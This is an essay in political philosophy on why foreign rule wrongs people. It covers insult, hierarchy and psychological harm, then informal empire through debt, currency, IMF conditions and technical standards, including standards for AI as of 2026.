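Stilz and Renzo argue that foreign rule is wrong because it prevents a people from making certain decisions together. Many who lived under it complained just as bitterly about how their rulers regarded them. In colonial Algeria, for example, French people commonly addressed Arab adults with the familiar *tu*, as they would a child. Such a complaint may mean that foreign rule insults a people, ranks them as inferiors, or damages how they see themselves. These claims are separate, since a servant ranks below an employer even if the employer is never insulting, and a person may laugh at an insult and not be harmed by it.

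### The insult of being thought incapable

Agrawal and Buchanan find the fundamental wrong of colonialism in an insulting belief, that the colonized could not manage their own affairs. They call this the "nonautonomy assumption" and argue that it opened the way to severe economic injustice and practices of humiliation. It is easier to take people's land if you believe they would waste it. They think denying people's capacity to run their own lives is more basic than denying them a share in political decisions. Because the assumption can outlast independence, they claim that their account makes sense of neocolonialism, while accounts that focus on political structure, such as Ypi's, Stilz's and Renzo's, cannot.

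Weltman's objection that a fundamental wrong is not the same as a wrong in itself also counts against Agrawal and Buchanan's criticism of Ypi, Stilz and Renzo. Agrawal and Buchanan reason that these three cannot be describing a wrong unique to colonialism, since many other regimes commit it, and so must be describing the fundamental one. Weltman points out that a wrong in itself may be neither unique nor fundamental. Fever, for example, always accompanies measles, but it also accompanies many other illnesses and does not cause the measles rash.

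This part of Weltman's reply seems right. Ypi grants that brutality accounts for most of what was wrong with colonial rule, and she deliberately sets that brutality aside. Her theory's failure to convey how deeply colonizers humiliated people is therefore not an objection to it. Likewise, Agrawal and Buchanan's theory does not establish whether benevolent foreign rule wrongs anyone.

Weltman also doubts that the assumption is fundamental, because he thinks some terrible cases of colonialism began without it. King James I's charter for Virginia let the colonists issue coins for trade with the native inhabitants, so its drafters expected to deal with rational people. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that Algeria's ruler had struck the French consul. The blow would have been less of an insult if the French had regarded the ruler as a child. Japan took Korea largely for its own security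 and standing, and Japanese officials there treated Koreans as potential Japanese citizens, which annoyed Japanese settlers who thought Koreans were barbarians.

The Virginia case is weaker than it looks, because the same charter of 1606 expresses the hope of bringing the "Infidels and Savages" to "a settled and quiet Government", which suggests that its drafters thought they had no real government. But Weltman has better examples in the history of European thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that American Indians were as rational as anyone, but still allowed war against them if they shut out peaceful traders and missionaries. Alexis de Tocqueville supported French rule in Algeria because it benefited France, and doubted that it brought the Algerians good government.

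States often took colonies for gain or security, and a low opinion of the inhabitants could come later. Agrawal and Buchanan can answer that this opinion still helped officials defend forced labour to themselves and to voters at home. That seems true, but it makes the insult more an excuse for the other wrongs than their source.

One could argue that even well-meant foreign rule is insulting, because governing competent adults for their own good implies that they cannot govern themselves. But foreign rule need not imply this if the ruler has other motives. Sweden could take over Canada for its forests without having any opinion of Canadians' competence. Overruling someone is also an insult only if the decision was hers to make, which is why a footballer has no such complaint against a referee. The insult therefore presupposes that a people has a claim to govern itself, so it cannot explain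 why the people has that claim.

### Ranking a people as inferiors

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider his self-respect injured. On this definition, whether rulers humiliate their subjects depends on whether they give them such a reason, not on what the rulers think. A slave who has grown used to his position has a sound reason whatever he feels, whereas a nobleman who feels humiliated by queuing behind a shopkeeper does not.

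In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Margalit and Raz had connected this idea with peoples, arguing that individuals' self-respect is tied to the standing of the groups in which they grew up. A British club in India that refused to admit Indians gave even those who would never have wanted to join a reason for resentment. A group may need its own government to protect its members from such treatment. But Margalit and Raz think the case for self-government depends on whether it would serve the group, so their argument does not show that every foreign ruler humiliates the people it governs.

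*The Pecking Order* (2023), by the American philosopher Niko Kolodny, comes closer to showing it. Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that unequal power or authority can put them there even if nobody looks down on them. We accept some inequalities because other factors limit them. A manager's authority, for example, ends with the working day, covers only the job, and lapses if the employee resigns. A state's power is much harder to escape, so Kolodny thinks citizens need an equal opportunity to influence what it does.

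Colonial subjects had no such opportunity, although their rulers' fellow citizens did. A London dustman could vote for or against the government that ruled Kenya when a Kenyan chief could not. Colonial rule therefore places one whole people beneath another, as well as placing subjects beneath their rulers as native despotism does. This helps explain why foreign rule should be worse than native despotism, a problem that arose with both Estlund's question and van Wietmarschen's proposal.

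The answer does not cover all foreign rule. In the nineteenth century Poles had no vote over the Russian tsar's government, but neither did Russians, so the two peoples were equal in this respect. Russia ranked Poles lower in other ways, for example by imposing Russian in their schools. Valentini's Sweden would not rank Canadians lower once they had equal votes. *Anthropologies of Social Life and The Critique of Relations of Inferiority* criticizes Kolodny's theory as too individualist. The criticism has some force here, because the Kenyan chief ranked low as a member of a group, and equal votes may not restore the standing of a group that others always outvote.

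### How domination changes the way people see themselves

Four writers who grew up under colonial rule each gave a different explanation of how it harmed people's minds. Aimé Césaire, a poet from Martinique, argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950) that colonial rule turned people into things to use and taught millions of them to feel inferior. He also made the more unusual claim that colonizing brutalizes the colonizer, who gets into the habit of seeing a man as an animal so that he can treat him as one with an easy conscience. Césaire thought that Europeans had tolerated this brutality overseas until the Nazis brought it to Europe.

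Albert Memmi, a Tunisian Jew who wrote *The Colonizer and the Colonized* (1957), thought that colonizers knew at some level that they had not earned their privileges. They justified these privileges by describing the colonized as lazy, which also gave them a reason to pay the colonized badly. The colonized met this portrait in every school and office and came to half believe it. Memmi adds that people with no part in government lose the habit of governing and then the interest in it. On his account, foreign rule causes the unreadiness for self-government that its defenders cite as a reason for staying.

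In Fanon's *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), the harm begins in childhood. Black children in Martinique read French stories in which the hero was white and the savages were black, and they sided with the hero. They did not learn that others counted them among the savages until they met white people. For Fanon, this happened when a white child in France cried out in fear at the sight of him, and he then began to see his own body as the child saw it.

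The Indian psychologist Ashis Nandy argued in *The Intimate Enemy* (1983) that the psychological harm of colonial rule can persist even in people who fight it. The British thought of themselves as manly and grown-up and of Indians as effeminate and childish. Many Indian nationalists accepted this ranking and tried to prove their manliness by reviving martial traditions. Gandhi had mocked the wish for English rule without the English as wanting the tiger's nature without the tiger, and Nandy admired him for rejecting the ranking itself.

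These accounts rest mostly on memoir, fiction and clinical experience. The writers had also spent years in European-style schools, where the rulers' opinion was hardest to avoid. A peasant who rarely met a European may have cared little what Europeans thought. American research also gives some reason for caution. In a 1989 review of studies of stigmatized groups, the psychologists Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major found that members did not generally have lower self-esteem than other people. They could, for example, blame prejudice for their failures. But a people can lose confidence in its own medicine or law without any of its members disliking themselves. Saeed's *So, what's wrong with colonialism?* centres on epistemic injustice, meaning wrongs done to people as knowers.

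### Self-government and youth suicide in British Columbia

The best-known statistical evidence on this question comes from Canada, whose government had banned Indigenous religious practices and languages and taken away parents' right to raise and educate their own children. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada’s First Nations* (1998), Chandler and Lalonde suggest that most people who think of suicide do not attempt it because they care about the person they are going to become, and that this concern weakens when someone loses the sense of being the same person over time. On this theory, adolescents are at risk because they change so fast, and the risk should be greater still when the culture from which they would build an identity has been badly damaged.

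To test this, Chandler and Lalonde studied youth suicide in 196 First Nations communities, called bands, between 1987 and 1992. The annual rate for native people aged 15 to 24 was 108.4 per 100,000, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province, but 111 of the bands had no youth suicides. They then recorded whether each band had won some self-government, had pursued its land claims early, had some control of its schools, health services, and police and fire services, and had a building for cultural activities.

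Each marker was associated with a lower youth suicide rate, and the difference was largest for self-government. The annual rate was 18.2 per 100,000 young people in bands that had self-government and 121.0 in bands that did not. It was 137.5 in bands with none of the six markers, while bands with all six had no youth suicides.

These figures rest on few deaths. Only 2,201 of the 17,902 young people lived in self-governing communities, and the lower rate there amounts to two of the 97 deaths. At the rate found elsewhere, there would have been about thirteen. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the deaths were independent, but suicides tend to cluster, and more than 90 percent of these occurred in fewer than 10 percent of the bands. Several suicides in one self-governing community in a single year could have changed the result considerably.

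The follow-up, Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, covers 1993 to 2000 and adds adults. For each marker, suicide rates were again lower in the bands that had it. Poverty explained little, since the correlation between suicide and an index of the bands' economic position was only 0.11. But self-government never appeared without other markers, and all but two of the self-governing bands had the other five, so the study cannot show how much of the difference is due to self-government.

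Causation may instead run the other way, because a community with fewer troubles has more energy for negotiating with Ottawa. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that a third factor may explain both the markers and the suicide rates.

Other researchers have questioned what the markers measure. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* suggests that they may reflect local administrative autonomy as well as cultural survival, and *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* classes five of the six as political. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* found that valuing their cultural identity more did not protect children, though it relied on their parents' impressions. If the political reading is right, the Canadian evidence bears more directly on foreign rule. But it comes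 from communities recovering from a deliberate attack on their way of life, so it can't show how a respectful foreign government would have affected them.

### Respectful rulers, contented subjects and native contempt

A foreign ruler who showed real respect would remove most of the insult of foreign rule. Japan's officials in Korea are a poor example of this, because they respected Koreans mainly as future Japanese, and by 1940 were pressing them to take Japanese names. Fanon raises a more general doubt. He observed that France had freed its slaves in 1848 by its own decision, and thought that people who receive recognition as a gift never learn what it is worth. This is close to Mill's argument from struggle. Recognition given as a gift also implies a difference in rank, since whoever can grant respect can usually withdraw it. Fanon's doubt would be much weaker if the ruler gave its subjects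 votes and enforceable rights.

For Margalit, people can be humiliated without feeling it, as long as they have a sound reason to feel humiliated. Valliere reports in *Hierarchy and Anarchy* that Kolodny makes a similar argument about rank. If people discovered an inferiority that nobody had noticed, some of them would still complain about the years before the discovery. Nobody had looked down on them in those years, so their complaint must be about the inequality of power itself.

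The claim about psychological damage is harder to defend. If resentment proves that foreign rule hurts people, and contentment proves that it has taught them to accept their place, then no attitude could count against the claim. Lee Teng-hui, who grew up in colonial Taiwan and became its first directly elected president, said that he had thought of himself as Japanese until he was 22. One could call that a colonized mind, but little else about his career suggests that he had learned to despise himself. To show damage in such cases, we would need evidence other than people's attitudes to their rulers, of the kind that Chandler and Lalonde tried to collect.

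Native rulers may also despise their own people. Haiti had been independent since 1804, but in 1941 its government backed a Catholic campaign to destroy the shrines of Vodou, the religion of most of its peasants. These peasants could make all three complaints, so none of them is unique to foreign rule. A defender of self-government can say that outsiders feel contempt more easily. This is probably true of most colonies but hardly true of caste, where the contempt comes from within the same society.

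B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's Untouchables, told Gandhi in 1931 that he had no homeland, because Hindus treated his people worse than cats and dogs. But he asked for a government of Indians, with safeguards for his own people against the rest. At a conference in London the year before, he had pointed out that Untouchables could not draw water from the village well before the British came and still could not. He later chaired the committee that drafted the constitution abolishing untouchability.

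## Rule through trade, debt and currency

Ambedkar asked for a government of Indians, and India got one in 1947. But even when a people has its own government, outsiders can make many of that government's choices. Historians call this informal empire. It is hard to say where it begins, since every large country has some influence over its smaller neighbours.

### The imperialism of free trade

*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), by the British historians Gallagher and Robinson, made the term "informal empire" famous. Gallagher and Robinson argued that Britain kept expanding its empire through the mid-nineteenth century, against the common view that it lost interest when free trade seemed to make colonies unnecessary and became imperialist only after about 1880. Between 1841 and 1851, Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong. Elsewhere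 it got what it wanted without annexation. They summarize the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

The most common method was a free trade treaty with a weaker state. In 1810 the Portuguese royal family, whom the British navy had carried to Brazil to escape Napoleon, signed a treaty that admitted British goods at a lower tariff than Portuguese goods. Under its terms, the obligations were perpetual. When Russia refused free trade, Britain encouraged grain growing in the Ottoman Empire, whose government it could pressure more easily. In Argentina, Britain seldom had to pressure anyone after the middle of the century, because Argentines who had grown rich from exports worked in local politics to preserve the conditions that foreign trade needed.

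*Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022) describes the long dispute that followed. The historian D. C. M. Platt attacked the evidence, arguing that British officials mostly asked for equal treatment of British traders and rarely intervened for investors. In 1992 Andrew Thompson called Britain's informal empire in Argentina "in essence a myth", though he later thought the idea still worth debating. Attard thinks the basic disagreement is about how broadly the word "empire" can be used before it loses any precise meaning.

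If Argentine landowners sold beef to Britain because it made them rich, and the government protected the trade because landowners ran it, it is not clear that Britain controlled anything. Gallagher and Robinson could reply that control works best through people who gain from it, but then both pressure and its absence would count as signs of control. They also hold that formal and informal empire differ only in degree. That may be true of what Britain gained, but a governor who answers to London differs in kind from a president who answers to Argentines.

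### Egypt's debt and the occupation of 1882

Egypt is a clearer case. It formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, but its hereditary ruler, the khedive, governed it almost as an independent state. Ismail, who became ruler in 1863, borrowed from European banks to pay for railways, canals, schools and palaces, often on terms that gave him much less cash than he had to repay. In thirteen years the debt grew from about £3 million to more than £90 million. He sold his shares in the Suez Canal Company to the British government in 1875 and suspended payments to his creditors the next year.

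European governments then took over his finances in stages. In 1876 European commissioners began to receive certain taxes directly on behalf of the bondholders, and two controllers, one British and one French, began to supervise the state's income and spending. Two years later an Englishman became minister of finance and a Frenchman minister of public works. To save money, the government put about 2,500 army officers on half pay, and a crowd of them attacked the English minister in the street. Ismail dismissed the Europeans in April 1879. Britain and France pressed the Ottoman sultan to depose him, and the sultan did so in June.

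Under Ismail's son Tawfiq, the controllers returned with seats in the cabinet, and the khedive could not dismiss them without their own governments' consent. A law of 1880 reserved about half the state's revenue for the debt. Early in 1882 the Egyptian chamber of delegates asked to vote on the other half, and the controllers objected.

By 1882 Colonel Ahmad Urabi led a movement of officers and landowners against the khedive and his foreign advisers. After riots in Alexandria killed about fifty Europeans and many more Egyptians, British warships bombarded the city, and in September a British army defeated Urabi. Gallagher and Robinson think Britain had several motives, including the route to India, the bondholders' money and fear of France. British ministers meant to restore the khedive and leave. But the British army had damaged the Egyptian government so badly that only British force could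 keep it in power, and the prime minister, William Gladstone, concluded gloomily that "we are an Egyptian government". The last British troops left in 1956.

Foreign rule arguably began before the army landed. The controllers held Egyptian posts and helped to govern Egyptians, but they answered to London and Paris. Genoa, by contrast, hired its podestà and could send him home. Renzo's distinction between yielding to a threat and losing authorship also applies here. When Ismail accepted controllers in 1876, he made a bad choice under pressure, as the man with the robber did, but by 1882 outsiders had already made the choice for the chamber.

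### Nkrumah on neocolonialism

Nkrumah, who had argued that people learn to be sovereign by being sovereign, decided within a few years of Ghana's independence that a state could be sovereign in name only. Nkrumah (1965), in *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism*, defines a neocolonial state as one that has all the outward signs of independence, but "its economic system and thus its political policy is directed from outside". In the past, he argues, a great power could turn such a state into a colony, as happened in Egypt. He thought this was no longer possible, so indirect control had become the main form of empire. The controller need not be the former colonial power, or even a state. He thought financial companies controlled the Congo, for example.

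Nkrumah's chapter *The mechanisms of neo-colonialism* describes how donors pay part of the cost of running a poor state and in return require it to buy their goods, lower its tariffs or let them review its economic plans. Nkrumah did not oppose foreign investment as such, and Ghana sought it. He wanted it to follow a plan made by the country's own government, and he said the issue was power, not how much the investor earned.

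He also blamed commodity prices. Between 1951 and 1961, the prices of raw materials other than oil fell by a third, while those of manufactured goods rose slightly. He estimated that Asia, Africa and Latin America lost $41.4 billion as a result. The figure depends heavily on its starting point, because the Korean War had pushed raw material prices unusually high in 1951. A fall in prices after a war boom is also weak evidence that anyone is directing a country's policy.

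Military ties are better evidence of an attempt at control. In another chapter, *Obstacles to economic progress*, Nkrumah reports that Libya received 17 percent of the bilateral aid Britain gave outside the Commonwealth between 1945 and 1963, mainly as payment for the use of bases. He adds that popular pressure had since made the Libyan government end the bases agreement, so the aid did not secure lasting obedience.

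Nkrumah admits that most of the African states he thought France controlled did not follow French foreign policy, and refused to recognize communist China although France had done so. He attributes this to international finance, which he thought favoured American policy and could overrule even France. If disagreeing with France also shows outside control, it is hard to see what an independent policy would look like.

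Nkrumah's best point is that an old colonial power at least had to explain and justify its conduct at home, whereas neocolonialism gives it "power without responsibility". He may overstate this, since parliaments seldom paid attention to the colonies. But King Leopold's critics knew he was to blame for the abuses in the Congo, and in 1908 they forced him to give it up. Responsibility is harder to assign when a finance minister cuts the health budget to satisfy a lender, because the minister can blame the lender and the lender can reply that the minister signed the agreement.

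### The CFA franc

Fourteen countries in West and Central Africa use the CFA franc, a currency that France created for its colonies in 1945. France guarantees that it can be exchanged at a fixed rate, originally for French francs and since 1999 for euros. In Nkrumah's time, the member states kept their French franc earnings in accounts at the French Treasury, and Frenchmen sat on the governing councils of their central banks. Nkrumah writes that monetary policy decisions required the agreement of these French members, and that France could block the accounts.

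In 1958 Guinea was the only French territory to vote against joining de Gaulle's new French Community. French officials left with government documents and even the light bulbs, and France stopped paying pensions to Guineans who had fought in its wars. In 1994, after years of pressure from France and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the CFA franc, which most other former French colonies in West and Central Africa still used, lost half its value against the French franc overnight. The price of imported medicine rose steeply.

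In 2019 France and the eight West African members agreed to end both the deposits at the French Treasury and France's regular seats on the central bank's governing bodies. They kept the fixed rate and the guarantee, and France may send a representative back to the bank's monetary policy committee if reserves run very low.

Defenders of the CFA franc point to stable prices. According to APS's *BCEAO* (2026), inflation in the West African zone was 2.4 percent in October 2026, within the central bank's target of 1 to 3 percent, and the bank expected growth of about 6 percent for the year. Ghana, which has its own currency, had inflation above 50 percent at the end of 2022. *L'arrimage du Franc CFA à l'euro est-il une source de non-compétitivité ?* (Ndiaye, 2026) questions the common claim that African countries would trade better if they could let a national currency fall.

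Critics reply that stable prices are not the only purpose of a currency. Gaydel (2026), in *Libéraliser les mécanismes de financement et repenser la parité du franc CFA*, asks how far the system finances production, industry and jobs, and wants to reconsider the parity with the euro. Others object more to the guarantee than to the results, because a guarantor can set terms. As in the wider dispute about good government, someone may accept the inflation figures and still think that Africans should decide how much inflation to risk.

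Much depends on whether members can leave the franc zone. Mali left in 1962 and returned in 1984, and Mauritania left in 1973. The present rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have expelled French troops and discussed a currency of their own, but Africtelegraph's *La CEDEAO fixe à 2027 le lancement de sa monnaie unique ECO* describes the project as still at an early stage, and all three countries still use the franc. Benin Web TV's *ECOWAS* (2026) reports that leaders of the other West African states reaffirmed in July 2026 their rival plan to launch a common currency, the eco, in 2027 among the countries that meet its economic criteria. They have missed earlier dates and have not settled whether the eco will keep a fixed exchange rate.

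If French opposition were the main obstacle to leaving the currency, we would expect the governments most hostile to France to have left already. They may stay because leaving would be too costly or because the currency is useful to them. Outside observers can't easily tell which.

### Loan conditions in Senegal

The IMF lends to states that cannot pay their foreign bills, on condition that they change their policies. In 2024, Senegal's new government announced that its predecessor had hidden large debts. allAfrica's *Senegal Secures $2.2b IMF Deal As Debt Restructuring Looms* (2026) puts the misreported borrowing at more than $11 billion and public debt at about 132 percent of national income. The IMF froze its existing $1.8 billion programme, and its staff did not agree to a new $2.2 billion programme until September 2026.

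Parliament, whose speaker Ousmane Sonko had once been President Bassirou Diomaye Faye's closest ally, then rejected the revised budget. According to Seneweb's *Sénégal* (2026), an IMF spokeswoman said the loan still required a budget consistent with the agreed policies, but that the Fund did not interfere in relations between the government and parliament. Africanews' *Senegal president bypasses parliament to advance $2.2 billion IMF bailout* (2026) reports that Faye put the budget into force by decree in November. Sonko called this illegal.

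The IMF has a reasonable defence. Senegal asked for the money, and a lender has good reason to check the accounts of a borrower that has deceived it. The Fund asked for a budget but did not ask for a decree. Such conditions also need not reflect the belief that other people are incapable, which Agrawal and Buchanan place at the root of colonialism, since Britain also had to cut spending in return for an IMF loan in 1976.

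Thurston, in *Checking in on Senegal's Debt Crisis*, answers that IMF programmes unsettle domestic politics so often that the Fund must know it, and that leaders who carry them out often resort to undemocratic measures. He also blames presidents' ambitions and weak institutions. Faye chose to issue the decree, so the Fund did not govern Senegal. But a deal that only the executive can sign gives the executive a reason to bypass the legislature. Egypt's chamber was in a similar dispute in 1882 over who approves a budget promised to creditors, though Egypt faced foreign navies and the IMF has none.

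### Telling control from influence

Four marks seem to separate control from the ordinary influence of a large country or lender:

1. The stronger party intends to direct the other country's policy.
2. Its demands reach many areas of life there.
3. Refusing them would be ruinous.
4. No one can hold it to account for what it does there.

Egypt after 1879 has all four features. Britain and France meant to direct its finances, and their influence over the budget affected the size of the army, the taxes on peasants and the work of the legislature. Ismail lost his throne within three months of dismissing the European ministers, and Urabi's defeat ended the country's independence. The Egyptians who paid the taxes could not punish the British and French governments, as voters in Britain and France could in theory.

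Germany has long bought about a third of Austria's exports. From the 1970s until the euro, Austria kept its currency almost fixed to the German mark, so its central bank had to follow interest rates set by the German central bank, on whose council no Austrian sat. Those rates affected every Austrian with a mortgage, but Austrians could not hold the people who set them to account. Few people would call this informal empire, because the German bank was setting rates for Germany and Austria could have given up the fixed rate at a bearable cost. Wide effects and a lack of accountability are therefore not enough to make a relationship informal empire.

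Intention is the most disputable mark. When the US central bank raised interest rates around 1980 to stop American inflation, Mexico could no longer pay its debts, and millions of Mexicans became poorer. They could fairly complain that Americans had ignored them, but hardly that Americans were directing Mexican policy. But a state that could direct its neighbour and does not currently want to resembles the kind slave-owner. Its intention shows whether it is using its control, but the neighbour can complain of domination simply because the state has that power. This distinction matters for network power, the pull of a widely shared standard, and for reliance on a foreign supplier of AI, where the power may exist before anyone decides to use it.

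Whether refusing an outside power's demands is ruinous depends on the situation used for comparison. A lender that denies a loan leaves the borrower with the debts it already had, while a fleet that shells a city adds a new harm. Countries can also sometimes refuse their creditors and recover. Argentina stopped paying most of its foreign bondholders at the end of 2001, and its economy shrank by about 11 percent the next year but then grew by almost 9 percent a year for several years. Part of the recovery came from letting its currency fall, which Senegal cannot do alone because it uses the CFA franc. Depending on both foreign lenders and a shared currency can thus make refusal more harmful than either would by itself. Rivalry among powerful states makes refusal less harmful. Nkrumah noticed that even a neocolonial state might be able to "change masters", as several did during the Cold War.

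By these criteria, the CFA franc was close to control in Guinea's time. In West Africa it now looks more like Austria's fixed rate, except that another government guarantees it and could ask for something in return. The Senegalese loan falls in between. The IMF openly intends to direct policy, and through the budget it affects most of what the state does. Votes at the Fund depend mainly on a country's financial stake, so the United States has more votes than all of sub-Saharan Africa. But the programme lasts three years, and Senegal could give up the loan without fear of invasion.

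### The failures of local rulers

Talk of neocolonialism can excuse bad government. Ismail took out the loans, and Senegal's own officials misreported the debts. Nkrumah also stood to benefit from blaming foreigners. By 1964 he had imprisoned opponents without trial and made Ghana a one-party state, and his spending left heavy foreign debts. In February 1966, a few months after his book on neocolonialism appeared, the army overthrew him, and crowds in Accra celebrated.

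Nkrumah gives a partial answer by arguing that rulers who owe their position to foreign backers have little reason to educate their people or raise their wages, so outside control helps to cause bad government at home. This fits some cases, but it makes the rulers sound like puppets. *Neocolonialism and the Poverty of Development in Africa* adopts the French political scientist Jean-François Bayart's idea of extraversion, in which African elites actively take part in their dependence on outsiders and use it for their own ends.

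Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), stole public money for decades. In 1978 the IMF placed a retired German banker, Erwin Blumenthal, in Zaire's central bank to control the accounts. He could not stop the theft and soon gave up, and in 1982 he reported that corruption left the country's creditors no prospect of getting their money back. Western governments and the IMF went on lending, largely because Mobutu was an ally against the Soviet Union, and their loans helped to keep him in power.

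The objection is right that foreign control does not reduce a ruler's guilt, but it is wrong if it assumes that blaming Mobutu more means blaming his lenders less. The people who had to repay the loans had a complaint against him for taking the money and against the lenders for handing it over after Blumenthal's warning.

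## Technical standards and network power

Senegal's lenders asked its government for a particular budget, but a government can also lose most of its choices when nobody asks it for anything. Britain had used gold as its money for more than a century when Germany switched from silver to gold in the early 1870s. Within about ten years most of western Europe had followed, largely because trade and borrowing were easier between countries that used the same metal. Nobody ordered Denmark or the Netherlands to give up silver, but each country that left made silver less useful to the countries that kept it.

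The American legal scholar David Singh Grewal calls the pull of a widely used standard "network power" in his book *Network Power* (2008). A standard, in his sense, is any shared way of doing things that lets people deal with each other, such as a language, a unit of measurement or a file format. In a talk about the book, Carnegie Council's *Network Power* (2008), he explains that a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, and that its growth can gradually eliminate the alternatives. People learn English, for example, mainly because so many others speak it, and rarely because they have compared it with other languages.

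Grewal thinks nobody had explained well what kind of power works without commands in an informal empire, and that the concept of network power fills this gap. Network power can exist where no one intends to direct anyone, so it may lack the intention that helped to identify control in Egypt.

Guzzini's review of *Network Power* (2009) highlights the distinction between free and voluntary choice, on which the book's argument depends. People join a dominant standard freely, because they decide to do it, but not voluntarily, because keeping to another standard would put them at too great a disadvantage. The choice becomes involuntary when a standard is easy to join but hard to adapt and hard to combine with others. Americans can go on measuring in feet partly because anyone can convert feet into metres.

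Wong, in *Review Essay*, calls it "a pedestrian observation" that the pressure to conform grows with the number of people who conform. She is right, but it is less obvious that nearly everyone might keep following a standard that nearly everyone would prefer to abandon.

### A standard that nine of ten states would rather leave

Suppose ten states trade with each other, and each uses one of two technical standards, A or B. A state gets points for how well its standard fits its own industries and laws, plus one point for every other state that uses the same standard. The state that wrote A gets 8 points for fit from A and would get 3 from B. The other nine, the followers, get 3 points for fit from A and would get 8 from B. All ten adopted A before anyone had written B.

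A follower now has 12 points, 3 for fit and 9 for the other users. If it leaves for B alone, it gets 8 for fit and nothing else, so it stays. Yet if all ten used B, it would have 17. Its choice depends on how many others have already left:

| Other states that have left A | Points if the follower stays with A | Points if it leaves for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
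| 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 9 | 3 | 17 |

A state gains by leaving only once three others have left, and the first to leave loses four points without knowing whether anyone will follow. If six followers left together, each would have 13 points and be better off immediately, whatever the rest did. So the followers could leave without the permission of the state that wrote A, but they would have to agree among themselves.

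Grewal thinks that people need organized politics to resist network power, because separate decisions produced it. His example is Hebrew, which individuals could hardly have revived as a spoken language by deciding one at a time to speak it. A converter would also help. If it gave a user of B half a point for each user of A, a follower that switched to B alone would have 12.5 points and would no longer need to wait for the others. Real governments are usually in a worse position than these followers, since switching costs money and they can only guess how well a standard that nobody has built would fit them.

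States can also plan for this pull. If six states write A for themselves, a follower gets 9 points by joining them and 8 by staying alone, so it joins although it had no part in writing A. In Public Ethics Radio's *Transcript of Episode 8, David Singh Grewal on Network Power* (2009), Grewal says the drafters of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment counted on something similar. From 1995 the rich countries of the OECD negotiated common rules for foreign investment among themselves, which some negotiators said would let them reach a "high-standards" agreement. Poorer countries, which needed the capital, could join later one by one. The talks collapsed in 1998 after loud protests, so we do not know how many would have joined.

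### Who writes international standards

Committees write most standards for manufactured goods. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied these committees in *New Global Rulers* (2011) and summarize their results in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), account for 85 percent of international product standards. At ISO each country is represented by one national standards body, which may be a government office or a private association, and Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the voting members of its committee, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

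Equal votes matter less than they seem to, because experts usually settle the text in working groups before the vote, and their employers usually pay for their time and travel. Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews. They conclude that influence depends less on a country's economic power than on whether its firms learn early what a committee is planning and then present a single position. European countries are well organized to do this for product standards, and European interests tend to win there. The United States is better organized for accounting standards, where American interests tend to win.

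This is encouraging for small countries, since organization is easier to acquire than a large economy. But Büthe and Mattli found conflicts mainly between American and European interests, and good organization may not be enough for a country with few engineers in the field. Singh and Sengupta (2025) write in *Sovereign AI* that even India lacks institutions for influencing international technical standards.

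A state that takes no part in standards committees may still have to follow the standards they write. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards wherever suitable ones exist. A government may depart from a standard that does not suit its needs, but it can expect to have to defend the decision if a trading partner complains. These rules add to the pressure that states already face to adopt the standard.

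### How one market's rules spread

*The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the law professor Anu Bradford, describes how standards can spread without international committees. The European Union regulates only its own market, but foreign firms that want to sell there must obey its rules. If making two versions of a product costs more than applying the strictest rule everywhere, they apply it everywhere. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put that port in the iPhones it released worldwide in 2023. Firms that already comply have a reason to ask their own governments for similar laws, so that their local competitors bear the same costs.

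Bradford thinks a market's rules spread abroad only if the market is large, its regulators are capable and strict, its consumers cannot easily move elsewhere, and firms cannot cheaply divide their production. She attributes the pressure to adopt a standard to the size of one market, whereas Grewal attributes it to the number of users, but the two can reinforce each other.

Firms can vary AI products by market more easily than phone chargers. In 2024 Apple delayed some AI features in the EU and Meta withheld a model there, and both companies blamed European regulation. South Korea has partly followed the EU. Its law, in force since January 2026, places special duties on high-impact systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU was looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections in November, which suggests that officials do not expect their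 rules to spread without negotiation.

### Standards for AI in late 2026

ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, which first met in Beijing in 2018. The American standards body runs the committee's secretariat, and the first chairman worked for the Chinese company Huawei. In 2023 the committee published a standard for how an organization should manage its AI systems, and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft have since been certified as following it. Nobody has to adopt the standard, but customers may come to expect a certificate once the largest suppliers have one.

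The EU decided that it needed its own standard because the international one is mainly about risks to the organization that uses AI, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, wrote one for quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it is the first harmonized standard under the Act, and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough. In terms of the example, the EU is large enough to leave the common standard without waiting for anyone.

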